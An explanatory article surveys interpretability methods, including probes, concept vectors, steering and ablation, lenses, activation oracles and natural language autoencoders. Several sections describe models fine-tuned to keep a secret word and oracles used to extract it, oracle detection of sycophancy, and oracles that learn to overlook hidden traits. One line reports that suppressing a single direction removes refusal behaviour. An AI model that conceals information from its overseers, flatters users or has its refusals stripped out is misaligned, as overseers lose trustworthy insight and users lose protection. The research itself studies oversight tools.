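Suppose each activation has two numbers and the concept is praise. Three texts with praise give (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3), and three texts without it give (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The means are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so their difference, v, is (3, 0). On average, praise raises the first number by 3 and doesn't change the second. To classify a new activation, researchers take its dot product with v as its score. They compare this with 10.5, the score of the point halfway between the means. The activation (4.5, 1.5) scores 13.5, so it counts as praise.

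A probe that looks for the widest gap between the same two groups would find a different direction, (1, −1). The first number minus the second is 3 in every text with praise and 0 in every other text. The probe uses the second number to cancel variation that has nothing to do with praise, which helps it detect praise. But adding (1, −1) to the model's activations to make its output more complimentary would also lower the second number, whatever that number represents.

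The difference of means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of texts, including things unrelated to the concept. If the texts with praise were also longer, and length added 4 to the second number, v would be (3, 4) and would reflect length more than praise. To guard against this, researchers usually compare pairs of texts that differ only in the concept.

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with labelled features already exists for the model, researchers can search the labels instead. A small language model turns the query and each label into lists of numbers, q and d, and the search ranks the features by how closely the two lists point the same way:

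similarity = (q · d) / (length of q × length of d)

Searching feature labels for a concept takes seconds and needs no example texts, but it finds a feature only if the label is right. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose label mentioned knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. Further tests suggested that the feature responds to informal French, so a search for "French" would have missed it.

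### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described an early method for detecting a concept in an image classifier and measuring its influence on the network's decisions. To study stripes, they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary.

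The next step is to ask whether a small push along v would raise the network's score for a class, such as zebra. The answer for a picture x is the directional derivative:

S(x) = (gradient of the zebra score at x's activation) · v

The gradient lists how fast the zebra score rises as each number in the activation increases. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so making the activation slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The final result is a share:

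concept score = (zebra pictures with S above 0) / (all zebra pictures)

Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the vector, typically 500 times, using a new batch of random pictures each time. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless direction. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test, while "striped" passed.

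The method showed that red mattered for fire engines and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a link nobody had trained the network to learn. To check the scores against a known answer, the team trained networks on pictures with captions such as "cab" written on them, some of which were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions, where a network that relies on captions does badly. The concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who instead looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a decision, could tell whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

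The concept score counts only the sign of each effect. A concept that slightly raises the zebra score in every picture gets a 1, the same as a concept that determines the classification. The vector also depends on the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

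### Control tasks

A probe can succeed from information that the network doesn't use, and it can also compute the answer itself. For example, if the activation identifies the word "bank", a flexible probe can memorise that "bank" is usually a noun, even if the network never computes parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from 1 to 45, the number of tags in their part-of-speech task, and kept it the same in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

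selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may do well on the first layer only because the word is easier to identify there.

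*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solver simply memorises each word's tag. Selectivity therefore measures how badly a probe memorises words. This is a useful warning about the probe, but it doesn't measure what the network represents. Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the network uses the concept.

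### Steering and ablation

Two common tests of use are steering, which adds the concept's direction to the activation, and ablation, which removes it. With v scaled to length one:

steering: new activation = a + αv

ablation: new activation = a − (a · v)v

The constant α sets the strength and sign of the push. In the praise example, v is (1, 0), so ablation turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). But none of the six texts had a first number below 1, so the output might change only because the activation is abnormal. A milder form of ablation sets the first number to 2, its average in texts without praise.

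Marin-Llobet and Ferrando steered the small language model Gemma 2 2B with a feature that they interpreted as Spanish language and culture. Given "Hello, my name is", the model normally continued with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With the feature strengthened, it continued with Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the same steering changed a holiday recommendation from Italy to "España". So the feature can push the output towards Spanish, but a strong push doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the feature.

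Ablation tests that reliance more directly. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model's score for the right name was on average 3.73 higher than for the wrong one, or odds of about 42 to 1. An SAE produced features that responded strongly to individual names. Ablating such a feature reduced the gap by 0.7, which would cut those odds roughly in half. But when Munigety ablated fifteen of them at once, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of prompts.

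The features therefore contribute to the answer, but the model can answer without them. One likely reason is that much of the information lies elsewhere, since the fifteen features explained only 31% of the variation in the activations. Features that distinguished names more sharply tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56). Changing the prompts, for example by rewording them, considerably weakened the features' effects, even where the features still responded to the names. These results come from one small model and one task, but they are a reason not to choose features by how neatly they respond to a concept.

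Some behaviours depend heavily on one direction. Munigety cites work in which suppressing a single direction in chat models removed safety behaviour such as refusing requests. If suppressing a direction changes the output and equally large changes in random directions do not, that is good evidence that the network uses the direction. A suppression that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may represent the concept in several places.

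### Agents that run the experiments

Finding a direction, testing it and revising the interpretation takes many small experiments, and researchers have begun to delegate them to AI agents. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the forerunner of these agents, MAIA. It combines GPT-4V, a model that reads text and images, with tools for studying vision networks. A user can ask which neurons in a layer respond to forested backgrounds, or what a given neuron does.

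MAIA often begins by retrieving the 15 images that activate a neuron most. It then writes short programs to test its hypotheses on new images. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate pictures of a bow tie on a pet and on a child and compare the activations. It can also edit an existing picture, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse. To reduce confirmation bias, it can have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the results without access to the earlier experiments.

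Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision networks. They used its descriptions to generate new images that should or should not activate each neuron. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than those of a system that only labels a neuron's top images, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts with the same tools. MAIA still needed human guidance because it sometimes tried to confirm its first idea or drew conclusions from only a few images. Later systems build on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives its agent more freedom in writing experiments, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts.

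Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent does similar work on language models and can also start without a particular feature to examine. It uses one loop to find features and another to explain them.

To find features for a concept, the agent assembles groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, and records how strongly every SAE feature responds to each prompt. It compresses these records to at most 50 dimensions, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting graph into densely connected groups. It then looks for features that are more active inside a group than outside it. This resembles the difference of means, applied to one feature at a time and scaled by the spread:

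effect size = (mean inside the group − mean outside it) / (typical spread within each)

The agent keeps features that have an effect size above 0.3 and pass further statistical tests, and a language model then screens them. For each of five language families, between 571 and 3,394 features met the statistical criteria, and the language model kept 6 to 30 of them. The features it kept were significantly more active on text in the right languages than on random text.

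The graph itself worked less reliably. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, its groups matched the true languages with a score of 0.315, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two standard clustering methods scored 0.130 and 0.118. On a smaller set of 3,400 prompts in 17 languages, the graph produced 271 groups with the same settings and scored 0.024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller dataset, but most users would probably start with even fewer prompts.

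The explanation loop keeps several competing descriptions of a feature. For each one, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the target model, and ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing. It then revises the descriptions to fix their weakest points. If two quite different descriptions do equally well, it reports that the feature has several meanings.

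Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the original one-shot description of each Gemma 2 feature with four successive revisions. A revision ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the revision loop, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With four revisions and one original, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The results for the two stronger models were close to that level, and the result for GPT-4o mini was below it. A fair test would compare the original with only the final revision, using new prompts.

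The French feature also shows how noisy the measures are. The best description, about informal French in discussions of technology, had an effect size of 2.53. Another description with almost the same wording scored −0.72, meaning the feature was more active on the control prompts than on the prompts meant to activate it.

Better evidence comes from a small transformer trained on Python code, with most of its weights at zero. Researchers had spent about a day analysing it by hand and identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks correctly. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. It missed another because that neuron responds to both single and double quotes and so doesn't distinguish the groups of prompts the agent was comparing. The search can find only what differs between the groups it starts with, and someone still has to choose those groups.

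### Concepts that people have no name for

Researchers can't write example prompts for a concept that nobody has thought of. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because programs play it better than people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that its activations correspond to many human chess concepts. But human concepts may not cover everything a chess network represents. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in another strong network, concepts such as control of the centre could be recovered with up to 85% accuracy from early layers, but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. This drop doesn't show what the deeper layers represent instead.

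Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the missing concepts without naming them first. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so each position gives a continuation that it prefers and others that it rejects. The team looked for a direction v that scores the preferred continuation at least as high as a rejected one at every step t:

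minimise the sum of |vᵢ|, subject to v · (preferred activation at t) ≥ v · (rejected activation at t)

Minimising the sum favours directions that use few of the activation's numbers. A direction of all zeros satisfies the formula as written, so the search has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves, on positions that exemplify a concept, and tested it on new ones. It improved more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement for a student that didn't already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in human games and from patterns in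 AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive however many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

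| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. With so few puzzles, differences in difficulty could explain part of the gain. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The training of the earlier AlphaZero version included a comparison with random positions, but the human study did not, so it can't show whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.

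The grandmasters learned from examples alone, because nobody had a good description to give them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, it prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the shared idea is to exploit the opponent's weaknesses while improving the placement of one's own pieces, but they warn that this description may be incomplete. Existing words stand for familiar ideas, so describing a new concept accurately may require a new word as well as a set of examples.

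## Can a model be trained to answer questions about activations?

A reader takes an activation as input and turns it into text, whereas an explainer is given only texts. The simplest readers need no training and output a list of words. More recent ones are language models that take an activation along with a question in plain language.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the matrix W with which a model scores possible next tokens and applies it early, to an activation h from a middle layer:

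logit lens = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation the same way the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but mostly gives nonsense in early ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this happens because a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with W.

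Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the activation at position t would change the model's final activations at that position and every later one. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, and they average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

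J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(activation at t), for t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and W scores "river" by the first and "money" by the second. An early layer stores the concept of a river in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. For the activation (0, 3), the logit lens wrongly ranks "money" highest. The matrix J swaps the two numbers, which gives (3, 0), so the Jacobian lens ranks "river" highest. If J left every activation unchanged, the two lenses would be the same.

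Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from what it leads to in one particular text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why this works by relating the averaged matrix to the best linear readout of the model's upcoming output. An older alternative, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the intermediate steps.

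In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words was in the sentence. The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. They asked it to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials.

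The lens covers only part of an activation. The few directions it finds active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also finds only concepts that match a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts are related. A list such as "user", "gift" and "secret" could mean that the user is hiding a gift or has just discovered one.

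### Placing an activation in another prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, get whole phrases from an activation by inserting it into a new prompt. Suppose a researcher runs the target model on a text about Italy and saves the activation at "Italy". The researcher then gives a copy of the model the prompt "The official currency of ?" and replaces the activation at the question mark with the saved one. If the method works, the copy continues as if the prompt had mentioned Italy and writes that the currency is the euro.

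Neither method trains the copy for this task, and both are brittle. The saved activation comes from the middle of the network, but it often enters the copy near the start, where the model normally receives the starting list for a token. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026; first released in late 2024) attributes the brittleness to this mismatch and proposes training the copy to fix it.

### LatentQA

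Training a model to answer questions about activations requires examples with correct answers, but nobody knows the full content of an activation. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the target model an instruction and then asking about the instruction's effects.

OpenAI's o1-preview wrote each example. In one, the assistant has a hidden instruction to show a brief sense of triumphant hubris, and a user mentions being hesitant about setting ambitious goals. One question is how the model will talk about past difficulties, and the answer is that it will make overcoming them sound effortless. The dataset has 16,732 examples, made up of 4,670 goals, 3,359 personas and 8,703 pieces of information to extract.

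The target model processes the instruction and the user's message together. In part of the training data, the researchers keep only the activations from the user's message, so that the reader can't learn to copy the instruction's words from the instruction's own activations. The activations from the user's message still carry traces of the instruction because of attention.

The reader, which Pan and colleagues call a decoder, starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt consists of a row of question marks followed by the question. While it runs, the researchers replace the activations at the question marks with activations from layer 15 of the target model. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to maximise:

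log probability of the correct answer, given the activations and the question

The researchers tried 25 combinations of where to take activations from and where to insert them. Taking them from the middle of the model and inserting them at the start gave the lowest error on new examples. Training lets the decoder adapt to the mismatch that causes problems for Patchscopes.

To compare the methods, Pan and colleagues took activations from phrases that mention a subject and asked for a fact about that subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3 8B, averaged over its first 15 layers.

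| Fact | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| A food's country | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| An athlete's position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| An athlete's sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| A product's company | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| A star's constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

The decoder did much better than Patchscopes on most of these facts, although it had not been trained on any of these questions. But it may only need to recognise "Italy" in the activation and then supply the currency from its own memory.

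In another test, closer to the training examples, the target model had a hidden instruction to act as a famous person, and the decoder received activations only from the user's messages. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder led to the right choice from a list of 25 varied characters every time, and from a list of 25 scientists 92% of the time. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and 12%. The decoder is a copy of the target model, so both were smaller, and the drop could come from a weaker decoder, less informative activations, or both.

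Pan and colleagues also used the decoder for steering. They chose a question and the answer they wanted, such as that the model will speak like a pirate, and calculated what changes to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give that answer. They then adjusted the target model's weights to produce those changes. When they used this method to give the model a love of the Golden Gate Bridge, its answer to a question about the colour of the sky also praised the bridge's shade of orange. They take this as evidence that the decoder reads activations correctly. The result shows that the decoder is sensitive to changes that affect behaviour, but an individual answer can still be wrong, and they acknowledge that the decoder's answers may be made up.

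### How an activation oracle works

The LatentQA decoder was trained mostly on questions about instructions and personas. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, called activation oracles, on a wider mix of tasks and tested them on questions quite unlike those in training. They built oracles for four target models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. As in LatentQA, each oracle starts as a copy of its target model.

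An oracle's prompt lists the layer the activations come from, one question mark for each activation, and then the question. For three activations from layer 18 of a model that has just processed a film review, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

The researchers insert the activations after the oracle's second layer. If h is the oracle's own activation at a question mark, and v is the activation from the target model, then:

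new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars stand for length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h gives the added part the same length as h, the oracle's own activation. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), their lengths are 5 and 20, so the added part is (0, 5) and the new activation is (3, 9).

This scaling lets an oracle accept vectors of very different lengths, such as an SAE feature's direction or the difference between two models' activations. It also discards the length of v, so the oracle can't tell a strong activation from a weak one that points the same way. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h, as in LatentQA, but during training the oracle's activations at the question marks became as much as 100,000 times longer by the layer where they replaced h.

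The training set has about one million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | What are the next 10 tokens? | The actual text |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | No |
| Hidden instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional |

The text-prediction examples need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from any collection of text. The classification examples come from seven existing datasets that cover topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether one sentence follows from another. The activations come from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the target model. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and training the one for the much larger Llama 3.3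 70B took 90 chip-hours on a newer type.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose someone has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about the word "tree" but never says it. An investigator has this model and an oracle trained on the version from before the fine-tuning.

The investigator first gives the target model a prompt that demands the secret word, then takes the activation halfway through the network at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At that marker, the model has processed the whole demand but has not written anything. The model would deflect if it replied, but the investigator needs only the activation.

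Next, the investigator gives the oracle a prompt with the layer number, one question mark and the question "What is the secret word in this text?" After the oracle runs its first two layers, the program adds the rescaled activation at the question mark. The oracle then runs its remaining layers and writes its answer one token at a time. If it succeeds, the answer contains "tree", a word that appears in neither prompt.

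Across 20 such models, the oracle found the word only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Results also depend on which activations the investigator chooses. The single activation at the marker worked better for this game, but activations from the whole prompt worked better on the other tasks the researchers compared. In a real investigation, the investigator wouldn't know the right answer in advance and so couldn't easily tell which choice was better.

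### More varied training and facts absent from the input

Karvonen and colleagues added the three kinds of training data one after another and compared the resulting oracles. The oracle trained on all three did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

Adding a dataset increases both the variety and the number of examples, so the researchers also compared two oracles for Qwen3-8B that each trained on 400,000 examples. One trained only on hidden instructions and classification, while text prediction made up 60% of the other's examples. The second did better on most tests despite training on far fewer questions with labelled answers, and training on the full million examples improved the results further. This suggests that oracles can improve without more hand-made questions.

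One experiment tested whether an oracle could recover facts that were not in the input. The researchers invented 100 people, each with a country and five favourites, including a food, a sport and a board game. They shuffled these details so that a person's name gave no clue to them. For example, Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy and likes jollof rice, sangria and cricket. They fine-tuned each target model on 500 short texts about each person. The target prompt contained only a sentence such as "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the oracle had to answer questions about the person, such as what their favourite food is.

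The oracle had never trained on these facts, because its training used the original model. For the open models, an untrained copy answered about 5% of the questions correctly, and the full oracle answered about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly, but adding other kinds of training data made no clear difference for that model.

So some of the information must come from the activations, but most of the answers were still wrong. The oracle may not be the only cause of these errors. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. The models may not retrieve a person's favourite food until they are asked about it, in which case the activations at the person's name would not contain it. In a similar dataset, trained probes recovered only 25% of the facts.

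### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

Like a flexible probe, an oracle may compute an answer that the target model never computed. In December 2025, Vincent Huang and colleagues proposed a more restricted design, the predictive concept decoder. Its encoder turns activations into a short list of active concepts, much as an SAE does. A language model then receives only this list and a question. The two parts are trained together to predict the target model's behaviour, so the encoder learns concepts useful for prediction.

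The list of active concepts makes the decoder's answers easier to check. If the decoder answers that the target model is following a hint, an investigator can see whether any of the active concepts relates to hints. But the concepts are unlabeled, so an explainer has to describe them, and its descriptions may be too broad or miss a second meaning. The decoder also can't report anything the encoder leaves out, and it can give a wrong answer even when the list is accurate.

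### Guesses, vague answers and the wording of questions

An oracle gives an answer even when the activation doesn't contain one. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and they report that it frequently guesses wrong. Questions that take something for granted make such guesses more likely. For example, if someone asks for the secret word when the target model has none, the oracle is still likely to name one. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the project, adds that an oracle may miss anything nobody asks about. An oracle also takes more compute than a probe, because it has to run once for every token of its answer.

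The wording of the question matters too. For each secret-keeping task, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and reported results for the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. A user without known answers to compare against can't choose the wording this way.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a related problem: oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. When asked whether a response was sycophantic (told the user what they wanted to hear), the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But when a sycophantic response was paired with an honest one, the oracle's score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for the sycophantic response in 83% of possible pairs. The oracle therefore had useful information that didn't show in its plain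 answers. These relative scores also changed less with the question's wording than the plain answers did. They are most useful for comparing many responses, since a single score is hard to interpret.

Bauer and colleagues set out to fix two common complaints, that oracles invent details and that their answers are too vague to check. They made four changes:

- They replaced the LatentQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.
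- They used text written by the target model, instead of web pages, for the text-prediction task.
- They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once, about two thirds of the way through the model.
- They doubled the length of the vector added at each question mark.

AObench, a set of 11 tests for oracles, measures the effect of the new training method. One test uses identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers change, as they should if it uses more than the tokens themselves. In others, the oracle must say which number the target model is about to produce, or whether the target model is about to reconsider its reasoning. On a scale where 0 means chance, the original training method scored 0.244 and the new one 0.435. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310, more than any other single change. Doubling the vector's length hardly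 affected the overall score, but it raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%.

The same team designed the changes and the benchmark, and several of the tests concern written reasoning, which the new training questions also come from. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still frequently invent things. The oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched simple linear probes but never clearly beat them.

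They also offer two remedies that need no new training. One is to provide more activations. When asked why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The other is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. In the guessing game, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of cases with an answer. Checking for agreement can filter out wrong guesses that vary between replies, but not a mistake the oracle makes every time.

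### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles did worse after training on activations from the model under investigation. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy, using the same questions as Karvonen and colleagues, and tested how often each oracle could name the hidden words.

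The results were clearest for copies that gave hints and had trained only on the guessing game:

| Oracle's training activations | Hidden word recovered |
|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% |
| From a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| From a model hiding the same word | 35% |

The loss was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse.

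The information still reached the oracle. A probe on the oracle's activations could identify the hidden word far more often than chance, even though the oracle didn't name it. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again. The oracle had apparently learned to leave the word out of its answers, probably because traces of "leaf" were present throughout its training but were hardly ever relevant to the correct answer, so it learned to ignore them.

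The experiment covers one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse outright instead of giving hints. Bersia and Gaintseva inserted activations at the oracle's layer 18 rather than at the standard position after its second layer, so the standard design may behave somewhat differently. Even so, the result supports training an oracle on an earlier version of the target model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. But if the model acquired a trait in its original training, there may be no earlier version without it. If traces of that trait appear in nearly every activation, an oracle trained on the model could learn to ignore it in the same way.

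## Can a model learn to describe activations without labelled answers?

Researchers can train an activation oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about an instruction they wrote or the surrounding text. Investigators often want to know what a model is planning to write or what it has inferred about the user, but no labelled answers exist for those questions.

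A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without labelled answers. One model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They credit Slava Chalnev with independently developing a closely related method at about the same time, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with a similar proposal from 2023.

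A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns by rebuilding activations, but it uses features that someone then has to interpret, while an NLA uses text that anyone can read. However, a language model writes that text, and it can write things that the activation does not contain.

### From activation to text and back

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model. One part, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request for four or five snippets describing a vector, with a placeholder where the vector goes. The program rescales the activation to a fixed length and replaces the placeholder's embedding with it. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time.

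The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. If the original activation came from layer 20, the reconstructor keeps only the first 20 layers of the target model. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt, and the program takes its activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this activation lies in a different region of activation space from the original, because it comes from a model reading a description rather than the original text. A final learned step multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a vector to move it into the original's region.

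With h for the original activation, the whole round trip is:

description = verbalizer(h)

rebuilt h = reconstructor(description)

loss = average of |h − rebuilt h|²

The researchers scale every activation to length one before computing the loss. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and the rebuilt version is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 0 if they match, 2 if they are perpendicular and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

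### The reconstruction score

The loss is hard to interpret on its own, because activations from the same layer resemble one another. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average activation would already get part of the way. The reconstruction score measures the improvement over that:

reconstruction score = 1 − loss / (loss from always returning the average)

If always returning the average gives a loss of 0.8 and the NLA's loss is 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, so the NLA has recovered three quarters of the variation among activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the NLA does no better than always returning the average.

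The score compares only lists of numbers. It doesn't depend on whether the description is true, or even whether it is in English.

### How training works

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with exact copies of the target model, training was unstable. The verbalizer had never received an activation from a middle layer in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. They therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

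The prompt for these summaries asks Opus to list the features of the passage that a language model would use to predict the next words. For a passage about Korean history that breaks off in the middle of "Joseon", the summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the cabinet meeting that the text is about to describe, and the unfinished name. Opus never sees the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. After the warm start, the reconstruction score is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

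The main stage of training uses no summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Suppose the squared errors for four descriptions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3, so training makes the description with an error of 0.2 more likely and the one with 0.4 less likely. This is reinforcement learning, with the reconstructor's accuracy as the reward. Reinforcement learning is necessary because a description is a series of separate word choices, and the error can't be backpropagated through them to adjust the verbalizer's weights.

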